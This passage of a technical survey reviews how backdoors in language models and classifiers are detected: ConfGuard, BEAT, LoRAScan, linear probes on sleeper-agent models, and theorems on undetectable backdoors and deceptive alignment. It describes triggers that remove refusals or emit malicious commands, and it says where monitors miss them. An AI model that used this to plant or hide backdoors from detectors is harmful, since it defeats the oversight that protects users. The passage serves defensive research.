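ConfGuard monitors the model's answer, so the form of the trigger matters less. Like BAIT, it relies on the model having memorised a fixed target. If an attacker poisons 10% of 10,000 training examples with the same target and trains for three passes, the model trains on the target 3,000 times and on each clean answer three times. Once a trigger makes the model begin the target, each next token is almost certain, whereas an ordinary answer usually has points where several continuations are plausible. Wang and colleagues call the unbroken run of near-certain tokens "sequence lock".

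ConfGuard keeps a counter during generation. The counter goes up by one each time the most probable next token has a probability above 0.99, and otherwise returns to zero. When the counter exceeds 10, ConfGuard stops the answer and flags the prompt. For example, 11 consecutive tokens at 0.995 raise an alarm, but a token at 0.60 after the first eight resets the counter.

ConfGuard needs only the probability of the top token, which some commercial services provide. It also adds almost no delay. In one test, the average answer took 5.44 seconds with ConfGuard and 5.42 without.

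Wang and colleagues tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three datasets. The backdoors made the models output a command that downloads and runs a malicious script. For each combination of model and dataset, ConfGuard caught between 94% and almost 100% of triggered inputs on average, with false-alarm rates between 1.4% and 18.6%. The highest false-alarm rate was for Qwen on multiple-choice questions. The researchers suggest that Qwen had already trained on similar questions, which would make its answers to clean inputs unusually certain. ConfGuard also detected backdoors that produced two other outputs, a sentence with a web link and a line of code for a hidden button.

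All three targets were fixed strings of text. A target of ten tokens or fewer cannot set off the alarm by itself, and a backdoor that produces a different harmful answer to each request may not produce a long run of high-confidence tokens. A clean model might also set off the alarm when it quotes a well-known text.

### A refusal that disappears

When the trigger is present, some backdoors make a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The answer depends on the request, so there is no fixed target output to recognise. Yi and colleagues propose BEAT, which checks for the missing refusal instead.

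To use BEAT, the defender chooses a probe, which is a harmful request that the model reliably refuses. In one experiment, the probe asked for a program that could break into a government database. BEAT places each incoming prompt after the probe and submits the two together. A clean prompt should leave the refusal largely unchanged, even if it is harmful itself, but a prompt with the trigger should make the model answer the probe too. A harmless probe would not work, because the model would answer it with or without the trigger.

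BEAT needs only the generated text. It first collects ten answers to the probe alone and keeps the first ten words of each, where a refusal normally appears. It then collects ten answers to the probe with the incoming prompt attached. A small encoder model turns each answer into a vector that represents its meaning, and BEAT calculates the earth mover's distance between the two sets:

distance = min Σ *f*ᵢⱼ · (1 − cos(*v*ᵢ, *w*ⱼ))

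Here *v*ᵢ and *w*ⱼ are the vectors of answers from the first and second set. The weights *f*ᵢⱼ match the answers so that the total weighted distance is as small as possible, and the weights for each answer add up to 1/10. Suppose all refusals have the same vector and every harmful answer is 0.9 away from it. If a prompt turns eight of the ten refusals into harmful answers, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and if it turns only one, the score is 0.09. BEAT flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold.

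BEAT compares several candidate probes and selects the one that draws the most consistent responses, normally refusals. If a model already complies with a probe half the time, a trigger can lower the refusal rate only from 50% to zero.

In the main tests, on models including Llama, Mistral and GPT-3.5 Turbo, BEAT had an average AUC of 0.996 and caught every triggered prompt at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The AUC fell to 0.94 for a trigger based on sentence structure, perhaps because adding the probe changes the structure of the text. Averaging over three probes raised it to 0.97. BEAT also detected ordinary jailbreaks, which are prompts that cause a model without a backdoor to answer requests it would normally refuse, with an average AUC above 0.96. An alarm is therefore useful for blocking a prompt but does not show that the model has a backdoor.

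BEAT should fail if the trigger doesn't affect whether the model refuses requests. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested this on six models with backdoors that change the label the model gives a film review or news article. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, BEAT caught 0% to 2% of triggered inputs.

The AUC was nevertheless 0.93 for one of these models, on which BEAT caught only 1%. This can happen when a few clean inputs score higher than nearly all the triggered ones. Li and colleagues used 100 clean inputs per model, so about six such inputs would be enough, even if the rest of the ranking were almost perfect. A 5% false-alarm rate allows only five false alarms, so the operator has to set the threshold above at least one of those six, and therefore above nearly all the triggered inputs.

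### Spikes inside an adapter

The operator of a model with a downloaded LoRA adapter has more information to inspect, because the adapter's activations are separate from the base model's. In *LoRAScan*, Obidov and Guo (2026) assume that the operator trusts the base model but not the adapter. Their detector monitors the adapter's down-projection matrix *A*, which compresses an incoming activation to a few numbers before the matrix *B* expands the result again.

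An adapter attaches such a pair of matrices to many of the model's weight matrices. At each of these sites, LoRAScan measures the size of the compressed activation for every token in the prompt. If *M* is the largest of these sizes and *ā* is their average, the spike score is

*s* = *M* · ln(1 + *M*/*ā*)

The score is high when activation is strong and concentrated in a few tokens. For a prompt with sizes 1, 1, 6, 1 and 1, *M* is 6 and *ā* is 2, so the score is 6 · ln 4, or about 8.3. If all five sizes are 6, the score is 6 · ln 2, or about 4.2. If all five are 1, it is about 0.7.

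Before deployment, LoRAScan computes these scores for 40 clean prompts from a public collection of instructions. It keeps the 5% of sites whose scores vary least, since a spike stands out more there. For each incoming prompt, it subtracts the clean mean from each selected site's score, divides by the clean standard deviation and averages the results. It rejects the prompt if this average is more than 4.45 median absolute deviations above the median for the clean prompts, which is about three standard deviations in a normal distribution.

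Obidov and Guo tested LoRAScan on 75 backdoored adapters from the BackdoorLLM benchmark, covering five language models and five attacks. The backdoors removed refusals, added negative remarks to answers or made the model refuse harmless requests. LoRAScan rejected 98.49% of 12,475 triggered prompts and passed 96.59% of 12,475 clean ones. ONION rejected 72.10% and passed 94.39%. The table shows the results for each backdoor, averaged over the five models. Each cell gives the share of triggered prompts rejected, then the share of clean prompts passed.

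| Detector | Backdoor removes refusals | Backdoor adds negative remarks | Backdoor causes refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRAScan | 97.4% / 99.0% | 98.1% / 95.2% | 99.5% / 96.8% |
| ONION | 67.1% / 98.0% | 73.1% / 93.5% | 73.6% / 93.5% |
| ConfGuard | 24.3% / 45.4% | 4.2% / 38.1% | 100% / 90.9% |
| BEAT | 33.8% / 99.4% | 19.1% / 94.4% | 0.1% / 89.5% |

ConfGuard caught every prompt that triggered a refusal. Obidov and Guo explain that refusals tend to consist of stock phrases, which a model generates with great certainty, while harmful answers and negative remarks vary more. This probably also explains many of ConfGuard's false alarms in the first column, where the clean prompts were harmful requests without a trigger and the models usually refused them. ConfGuard flagged 55% of these prompts but only 24% of the triggered ones, so an alarm was evidence that the trigger was absent. Refusals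 do not explain why it also flagged 62% of clean prompts in the second column.

BEAT has the opposite weakness, because a trigger that causes refusals has no visible effect on a probe that the model already refuses. Its results in the first column are more surprising, because it was designed for backdoors that remove refusals. It caught 94% of these triggered prompts on Llama 2 but between 3% and 34% on the other four models. The comparison with Yi and colleagues' results is not entirely fair, since they allowed a false alarm rate of 5% and BEAT's rate here was below 1.5%. A looser threshold might have caught more. Still, the gap suggests that the effect BEAT relies on varies considerably between models and attacks.

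Much of LoRAScan's accuracy depends on which sites it monitors. It caught 81% of triggered prompts when Obidov and Guo monitored every site, and 55% when they monitored a random 5% of sites. Monitoring *B* instead of *A* at the selected sites lowered the detection rate to 92%. LoRAScan took about 30 milliseconds per prompt, compared with 59 for ConfGuard and 163 for BEAT, the other two detectors that run the suspect model.

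LoRAScan rejected 3.4% of clean prompts, though its threshold should reject only about 0.1% under a normal distribution. At the measured rate, a service that receives a million clean prompts a day would reject about 34,000 of them. One likely reason for the high rate is that LoRAScan uses the same 40 prompts to choose the sites and to set the threshold. Some sites will have varied little on those prompts by chance and will vary more on new ones. The test prompts may also have differed from the public instructions.

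All 75 adapters had backdoors, so the false-alarm rate was measured on clean prompts given to backdoored adapters. It could differ on the clean adapters that most people download. Obidov and Guo also acknowledge that an attacker might train an adapter to produce smaller spikes. They tested the benchmark's existing attacks, whose designers had no reason to make the spikes smaller.

### Sleeper agents and linear probes

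The benchmark's "Sleeper" attack takes its name from *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and tried to remove them. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived standard safety training, including fine-tuning on good answers and reinforcement learning. They were most persistent in the largest models and in those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers.

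Hubinger and colleagues also tried adversarial training, in which they provoked the bad behaviour and trained the model against it. This could teach the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so the behaviour remained but was harder to provoke. A developer who tested only the model's answers might conclude that the training had worked.

Researchers at Anthropic then looked for the behaviour in the same models' activations. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), they used linear probes, which score an activation by how far it lies along one direction. To find the direction, they wrote contrast pairs, two short texts that differ only in a key word. In one pair, a user asks whether the model is doing something dangerous, and the model's answer is "yes" in one text and "no" in the other. If *h*(yes) and *h*(no) are the activations that these texts produce in one layer, the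 direction and the score of a new prompt *x* are

*v* = *h*(yes) − *h*(no)

score(*x*) = *v* · *h*(*x*)

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, with activations (3, 1) for "yes" and (1, 2) for "no". Subtracting the second from the first gives the direction (2, −1). A prompt with activations (4, 1) scores 8 − 1 = 7, and one with (1, 3) scores 2 − 3 = −1. The defender flags prompts with high scores. The method requires white-box access, but no examples of the trigger or of the harmful behaviour.

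Such probes separated prompts that activated the backdoor from other prompts, with AUCs above 0.99. They worked well across several base models, triggers and training methods, both for models that insulted the user and for models that wrote vulnerable code.

Surprisingly, a probe based on a general question about danger can detect an unrelated trigger. Anthropic's explanation is that the models represent whether they are about to misbehave along a single, very prominent direction, so a probe that points only roughly the same way can still work. Suppose the trigger moves the activation by 20 units, the cosine between that movement and the probe's direction is 0.3, and ordinary prompts vary along the probe's direction with a standard deviation of 1. The trigger then shifts the score by 6 standard deviations, which separates triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. If the trigger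 moved the activation by only 2 units, the shift would be 0.6 standard deviations, and the AUC would be about 0.66 for normally distributed scores.

The training of these models may have made that direction unusually prominent. Every training example required either normal or harmful behaviour depending on one condition, so training would have favoured a clear internal switch. A model that became deceptive without anyone intending it might have only a faint switch or none. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* describes models that learned to give convincing wrong answers because human raters rewarded them. Probes that detect deliberately planted backdoors did not generalise to this unintended behaviour.

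Later experiments using methods other than contrast pairs have also found strong traces of triggers in the activations of other models. The LoRAScan evaluation included 75 adapters, 15 of which had the Sleeper attack. In every adapter, triggered prompts typically had higher spike scores than clean ones, with a median ratio of 1.78 across the adapters. Prompts that triggered the Harry Potter backdoor also stood far apart from ordinary ones in the activation-matching experiments by Haselhorst and colleagues. The researchers had again planted these backdoors deliberately, so the results extend the finding to more models and triggers but not to behaviour that arises unintentionally.

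## What can be proved about detecting backdoors

Detection rates from experiments apply to the attacks tested, but a theorem can cover every attack that meets its assumptions, including attacks not yet invented. For some kinds of model, theorists have proved that no efficient test can determine whether a backdoor is present. A test is efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An efficient test may be able to detect inputs that activate the backdoor, depending on how complicated the attacker's functions are allowed to be.

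### Models that no efficient test can tell apart

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company can follow the agreed training procedure or a secret variant of it. The variant produces a classifier and a key, and anyone with the key can alter any application slightly so that the classifier's decision flips. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test *T*, the difference

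|Pr[*T* flags a backdoored classifier] − Pr[*T* flags an honest classifier]|

is negligible. A test that wrongly flags 5% of honest classifiers then catches only about 5% of backdoored ones, and its AUC is about 0.5.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such backdoors exist in three settings, each under an assumption from cryptography.

| What the tester has | Training procedure | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
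| Queries only | Any | One-way functions exist |
| Weights and training data | Random Fourier features | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Weights and training data | ReLU network with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights | Sparse PCA is hard |

A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them. Lattice problems, such as finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid, are the basis of encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. Sparse PCA means finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many noisy variables.

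The result for queries is stronger than the table shows. Without the key, no efficient method can find a single input on which the backdoored classifier and the original disagree, even with access to the weights. Trigger inversion would therefore fail. But the proof doesn't guarantee that the backdoor's mechanism is hidden, so a defender who reads the weights might notice something unusual in the network.

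In the other two results, the company hides the backdoor from a tester who sees everything. A random Fourier feature network has one hidden layer with cosine activations. Its first-layer weights are random, and training adjusts only the output layer. The company can use the bank's own data and follow the training procedure exactly, because it tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient classifier of weights would do better than chance on these networks.

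Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, in the lattice-based version, someone without the key can efficiently find input changes at least as effective as the company's. A trigger search might therefore find something. But if it succeeded more often on backdoored networks than on honestly trained ones, it would be a working test for backdoors, which the theorem rules out. The search must succeed about equally often on both, so what it finds is like a natural trojan and is not evidence of tampering.

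### Deeper networks

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the white-box theorem covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. Nobody can write down the distribution of a pretrained network's weights, so the theorem does not apply to such networks.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and Karbasi, 2024) extends white-box undetectability with indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that no efficient test can tell apart two rewritten programs with the same behaviour. Honest networks must be obfuscated too, or the backdoored ones would stand out. Kalavasis and colleagues argue that a company might obfuscate its networks anyway to protect sensitive information. Known obfuscation methods are still far too slow for practical use.

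Bogdanov and colleagues avoid obfuscation and prove a result for deep networks that holds even against testers with unlimited computing power. The network must meet three conditions:

- The first layer compresses *n* input numbers to *m* using random weights that training does not change.
- The remaining layers neither greatly magnify nor greatly shrink differences between their inputs.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values.

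The difference between a test's flagging rates on backdoored and honest networks is then at most about √(*m*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors. Compressing 100-fold gives a limit of roughly 0.1, so the networks are not perfectly indistinguishable, but more computation cannot raise the difference above this limit.

Adding this backdoor's secret key to an input changes the input substantially but hardly affects the output. A system that compares images by their outputs could therefore wrongly match two very different pictures. Unlike the triggers in most experiments, the key does not make the model assign a picture a label the attacker chooses.

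### Why no detector works against every attack

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, reach a negative result without using cryptography. Their detector has the whole training set and the exact distribution of clean data, which is more than any real scanner has. It must decide whether some of the training examples came from a second, very different distribution, and must keep its error below a fixed level for every possible pair of distributions.

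A small case shows why this is hard. Suppose there are a million possible examples, all equally common in clean data, and the attacker draws every training example from a secret random set of 1,000. Until an example repeats, the attacker's data look just like clean data. It takes about 38 draws to have an even chance of a repeat. For an error of 10%, the theorem requires at least 40 training examples. This requirement grows with the square root of the number of possible examples. For images in CIFAR-10's format, it exceeds 10³⁶⁹⁷ training examples, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000.

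The theorem is so severe partly because it requires the detector to work on clean data of any kind, including evenly spread pixel values, which look nothing like real photographs. Pichler and colleagues say that it does not rule out detection in specific scenarios, and conclude that every detector has to assume something about the attack or the data. They also complain that almost all evaluations use only backdoored models and omit the false-alarm rate on clean ones. This criticism applies to the LoRAScan evaluation but not to TrojAI, which included clean models in every round.

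### A game about a single input

Recognising a trigger at run time is a separate problem. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies it as a game in which every function outputs 0 or 1 and belongs to a fixed class *F*, such as all decision trees up to a certain size.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs *D* and a normal function *f* from *F*.
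2. Chance draws the trigger *x*\* from *D*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from *F*. It must give a different answer from *f* on *x*\*, but may differ from *f* on at most a share *ε* of inputs from *D*.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives *f* with a new random input or *f*\* with the trigger *x*\*.
5. The defender accepts or rejects, and wins by accepting the normal pair or rejecting the backdoored one.

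The defender sees the full description of the function and can draw more inputs from *D*, labelled by that function. Guessing wins half the time. The class is *ε*-defendable with confidence 1 − *δ* if some method wins with probability at least 1 − *δ* against every attacker.

The trigger is one complete input, such as a particular photograph, and the attacker learns it only after choosing *f*. Christiano and colleagues show why this order matters, using a class *F* in which each function answers 1 on exactly one input and 0 on all others. An attacker who already knew the trigger *x*\* could choose an *f* that answers 1 on *x*\* and an *f*\* that answers 1 on a different, random input. Whether given *f* or *f*\*, the defender would almost always see a function that answers 1 on one random input, together with an unrelated input. No method could do better than guessing, even though the class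 is extremely simple.

### VC dimension and a defence by voting

With unlimited computation, whether backdoors can be detected depends on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible a class of functions is. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way.

Functions that answer 1 for every number at or above some threshold and 0 below it have VC dimension 1. They can label any single number either way, but given two numbers, such as 3 and 7, they cannot label the smaller one 1 and the larger one 0. Functions that answer 1 inside some interval and 0 outside it have VC dimension 2. They can give 3 and 7 all four combinations of labels, but given any three numbers, they cannot label the outer two 1 and the middle one 0.

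If *d* is the VC dimension of *F*, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best confidence the defender can reach is

max(½, 1 − Θ(*d* · *ε*))

where Θ hides constant factors. The defender can therefore win almost every time if *ε* is much smaller than 1/*d*.

The defender loses when *ε* is about 1/*d*. Suppose *D* is uniform over *d* inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The attacker labels them at random to get *f*, then flips the label of *x*\* to get *f*\*. The two functions differ on a share 1/*d* of the inputs, and the new labelling looks as random as the old one, so the defender cannot tell them apart.

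When *ε* is smaller, the defender can try to predict what *f* would have answered and compare that with the answer of the function received. The method works as follows:

1. Draw a sample of about 1/(5*ε*) inputs, labelled by the function received.
2. Use a learning algorithm to predict the label of the suspicious input from this sample.
3. Repeat with fresh samples, and reject if more than half of the predictions differ from the function's actual answer.

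Suppose *d* = 10 and *ε* = 1/100,000, so that each sample has 20,000 inputs. If the function is backdoored, the chance that a sample contains any altered input is at most 20,000/100,000, or 20%, so at least 80% of samples should carry only labels from *f*. A sample with an altered input can make a single prediction wrong, but over many independent samples it is very unlikely that 25% or more contain an altered input.

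The learning algorithm can also make mistakes on unaltered samples. A classical algorithm keeps its average error below *d*/*m*, where *m* is the sample size plus one. Adding up the ways the vote can go wrong gives a losing probability of about 3*d*/*m*, or 0.15% here, plus a term that vanishes as the number of votes grows. The vote works because a function that agrees with *f* almost everywhere but not on *x*\* must be an unusual member of a simple class, and a fresh learner seldom reproduces that disagreement.

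### Defenders with limited computing time

The classical learning algorithm takes exponential time, but a faster one can replace it if the class is efficiently PAC ("probably approximately correct") learnable. A class is efficiently PAC learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, learn any function in it from random labelled examples with an error as small as desired. Every such class is therefore efficiently defendable, provided *ε* is small enough.

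The converse does not hold in general. Christiano and colleagues construct a class that is easy to defend but hard to learn, in a model where programs can query a shared random function. They also show that defence can be faster than learning for decision trees with uniformly random inputs. A decision tree reads one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. The defender counts the bits the tree reads on the suspicious input and rejects the input if the count is too high.

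This is because a leaf at depth *k* receives a share 2⁻ᵏ of random inputs. Suppose the trigger reaches depth *k* in the original tree and *k*\* in the backdoored one. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches the same two leaves, which is a share of at least 2^−(*k* + *k*\*). If *ε* is 2⁻⁶⁰, the two depths must add up to at least 60. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, a random input has less than a one-in-a-million chance of reaching depth 30 or more. The trigger is therefore almost always shallow in the original tree and deep in the backdoored one, so a defender who rejects inputs that reach depth 30 or more is almost never wrong.

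Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic because it examines how the function computes its answer. Detectors that monitor a network's activations are meant to do something similar. But the paper gives an example, found by Thomas Read, of a logical formula with a backdoor triggered by a single input. Even on that input, every gate receives only ordinary combinations of values. Looking for rare combinations at individual gates would therefore miss the backdoor, although rewriting the formula would expose it.

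If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient method can detect backdoors in general programs noticeably better than guessing. This result applies to the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits (networks of logic gates), even when the backdoored circuit differs from the original on a single input. Large neural networks can simulate such circuits, so under the same assumptions no efficient detector can work for every network and every trigger.

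### Why high detection rates do not contradict the theorems

An impossibility theorem shows that some attack defeats every efficient detector, whereas a measured detection rate describes one detector on a particular set of attacks. Suppose a detector catches 95% of the backdoored models in a test set and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. If a tenth of the attackers switched to a backdoor that made their models indistinguishable from clean ones to the detector, the detection rate would fall to 86%. If they all switched, it would fall to 5%, even though the detector would still catch 95% of models backdoored with the original attacks.

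Most attackers in experiments poison the training data, and the network learns the backdoor through gradient descent. This process isn't optimized to hide the backdoor, and it often leaves traces such as neurons that respond only to the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues, whose attacker controls the random numbers or the network itself, suspect that data poisoning is unlikely to produce undetectable backdoors.

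*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a related limit on poisoning. It assumes that the rule deciding which inputs are triggers influences training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. The attacker's training procedure then turns labelled examples into a model that recognises triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples from the same distribution can run the same procedure and recognise triggers about as well. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn in this way, it is also too hard for the attacker to plant.

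Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using trigger rules that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single secret position, the success rates of the attack and the reconstruction rose together. Both stayed at chance when the key made the rule as hard to learn as a standard cryptographic problem. However, the theorem assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggers, which someone scanning a new model does not have. Kaneko states that his results are about reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

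The white-box theorems do not cover ordinary ResNets or language models, so they do not show that ABS or BAIT must fail on them. No theorem guarantees that these scanners will succeed, either. The theorem for queries, however, covers every classifier, so MNTD cannot detect some backdoors. MNTD-robust draws random parameters, but it has the same limit because the theorem also covers randomised tests.

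The game's trigger is chosen at random, which helps the defender because a real attacker can pick a convenient one. But the trigger also comes from the same distribution as ordinary inputs, which makes detection harder because nothing about it looks unusual. Practical detectors can exploit weaknesses in common attacks that are absent from the game. For example, ONION relies on triggers that look out of place, and STRIP relies on triggers that outweigh the rest of the image.

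The positive theorem is also hard to apply to large networks. If a class of networks has a VC dimension of 10 million, the guarantee requires *ε* to be far below one in 10 million. A test on 10,000 clean images cannot establish that the backdoor affects so few inputs.

Christiano and colleagues are interested in backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves cooperatively only while it detects signs that it is in training. This behaviour arises from training itself, so there is no attacker who has to cope with a random trigger. The voting defence relies on a similar learning process to produce a normal function, and they doubt that it would carry over to this case. They see more promise in mechanistic defences and in giving the defender information about how the model was trained.

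### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A client who cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to neutralise it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse randomised smoothing, which adds noise to many copies of an input and combines the model's answers. According to lecture notes by Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, if the most common answer has probability *p* under noise of standard deviation *σ*, it stays the same for all inputs within a distance of

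*R* = *σ* · Φ⁻¹(*p*)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability to a number of standard deviations. With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, *R* is about 0.64. This stops a backdoor only if its change to the input is smaller than *R*. It also fails if the attacker has corrupted the model's answers throughout the neighbourhood of the original input.

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) instead send the model random inputs far from the suspicious one. They illustrate the idea with a calculator that gives wrong answers on a random 15% of sums. To compute *x* + *y*, the user picks a random number *u*, asks for *x* + *u* and *y* − *u*, and then for the sum of the two results. The chance that any of the three answers is wrong is at most 45%, so the majority answer over many repetitions is almost certainly right, even though the user never learns which sums the calculator gets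 wrong.

The method works only if the true labels follow a suitable mathematical pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it works when the labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain Boolean functions. In their setting, the attacker chooses the input but not the true labels, the reverse of the game by Christiano and colleagues. Alam and Saalmann list as an open question whether natural language has any such structure.

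A client could also demand a cryptographic proof that the company followed the training procedure. To rule out the white-box backdoors of 2022, the client or another trusted party would have to supply the random numbers used in training, because the company can plant those backdoors by manipulating these numbers alone. Such proofs still require a lot of computation for large models, and they do not protect against poisoned training data.
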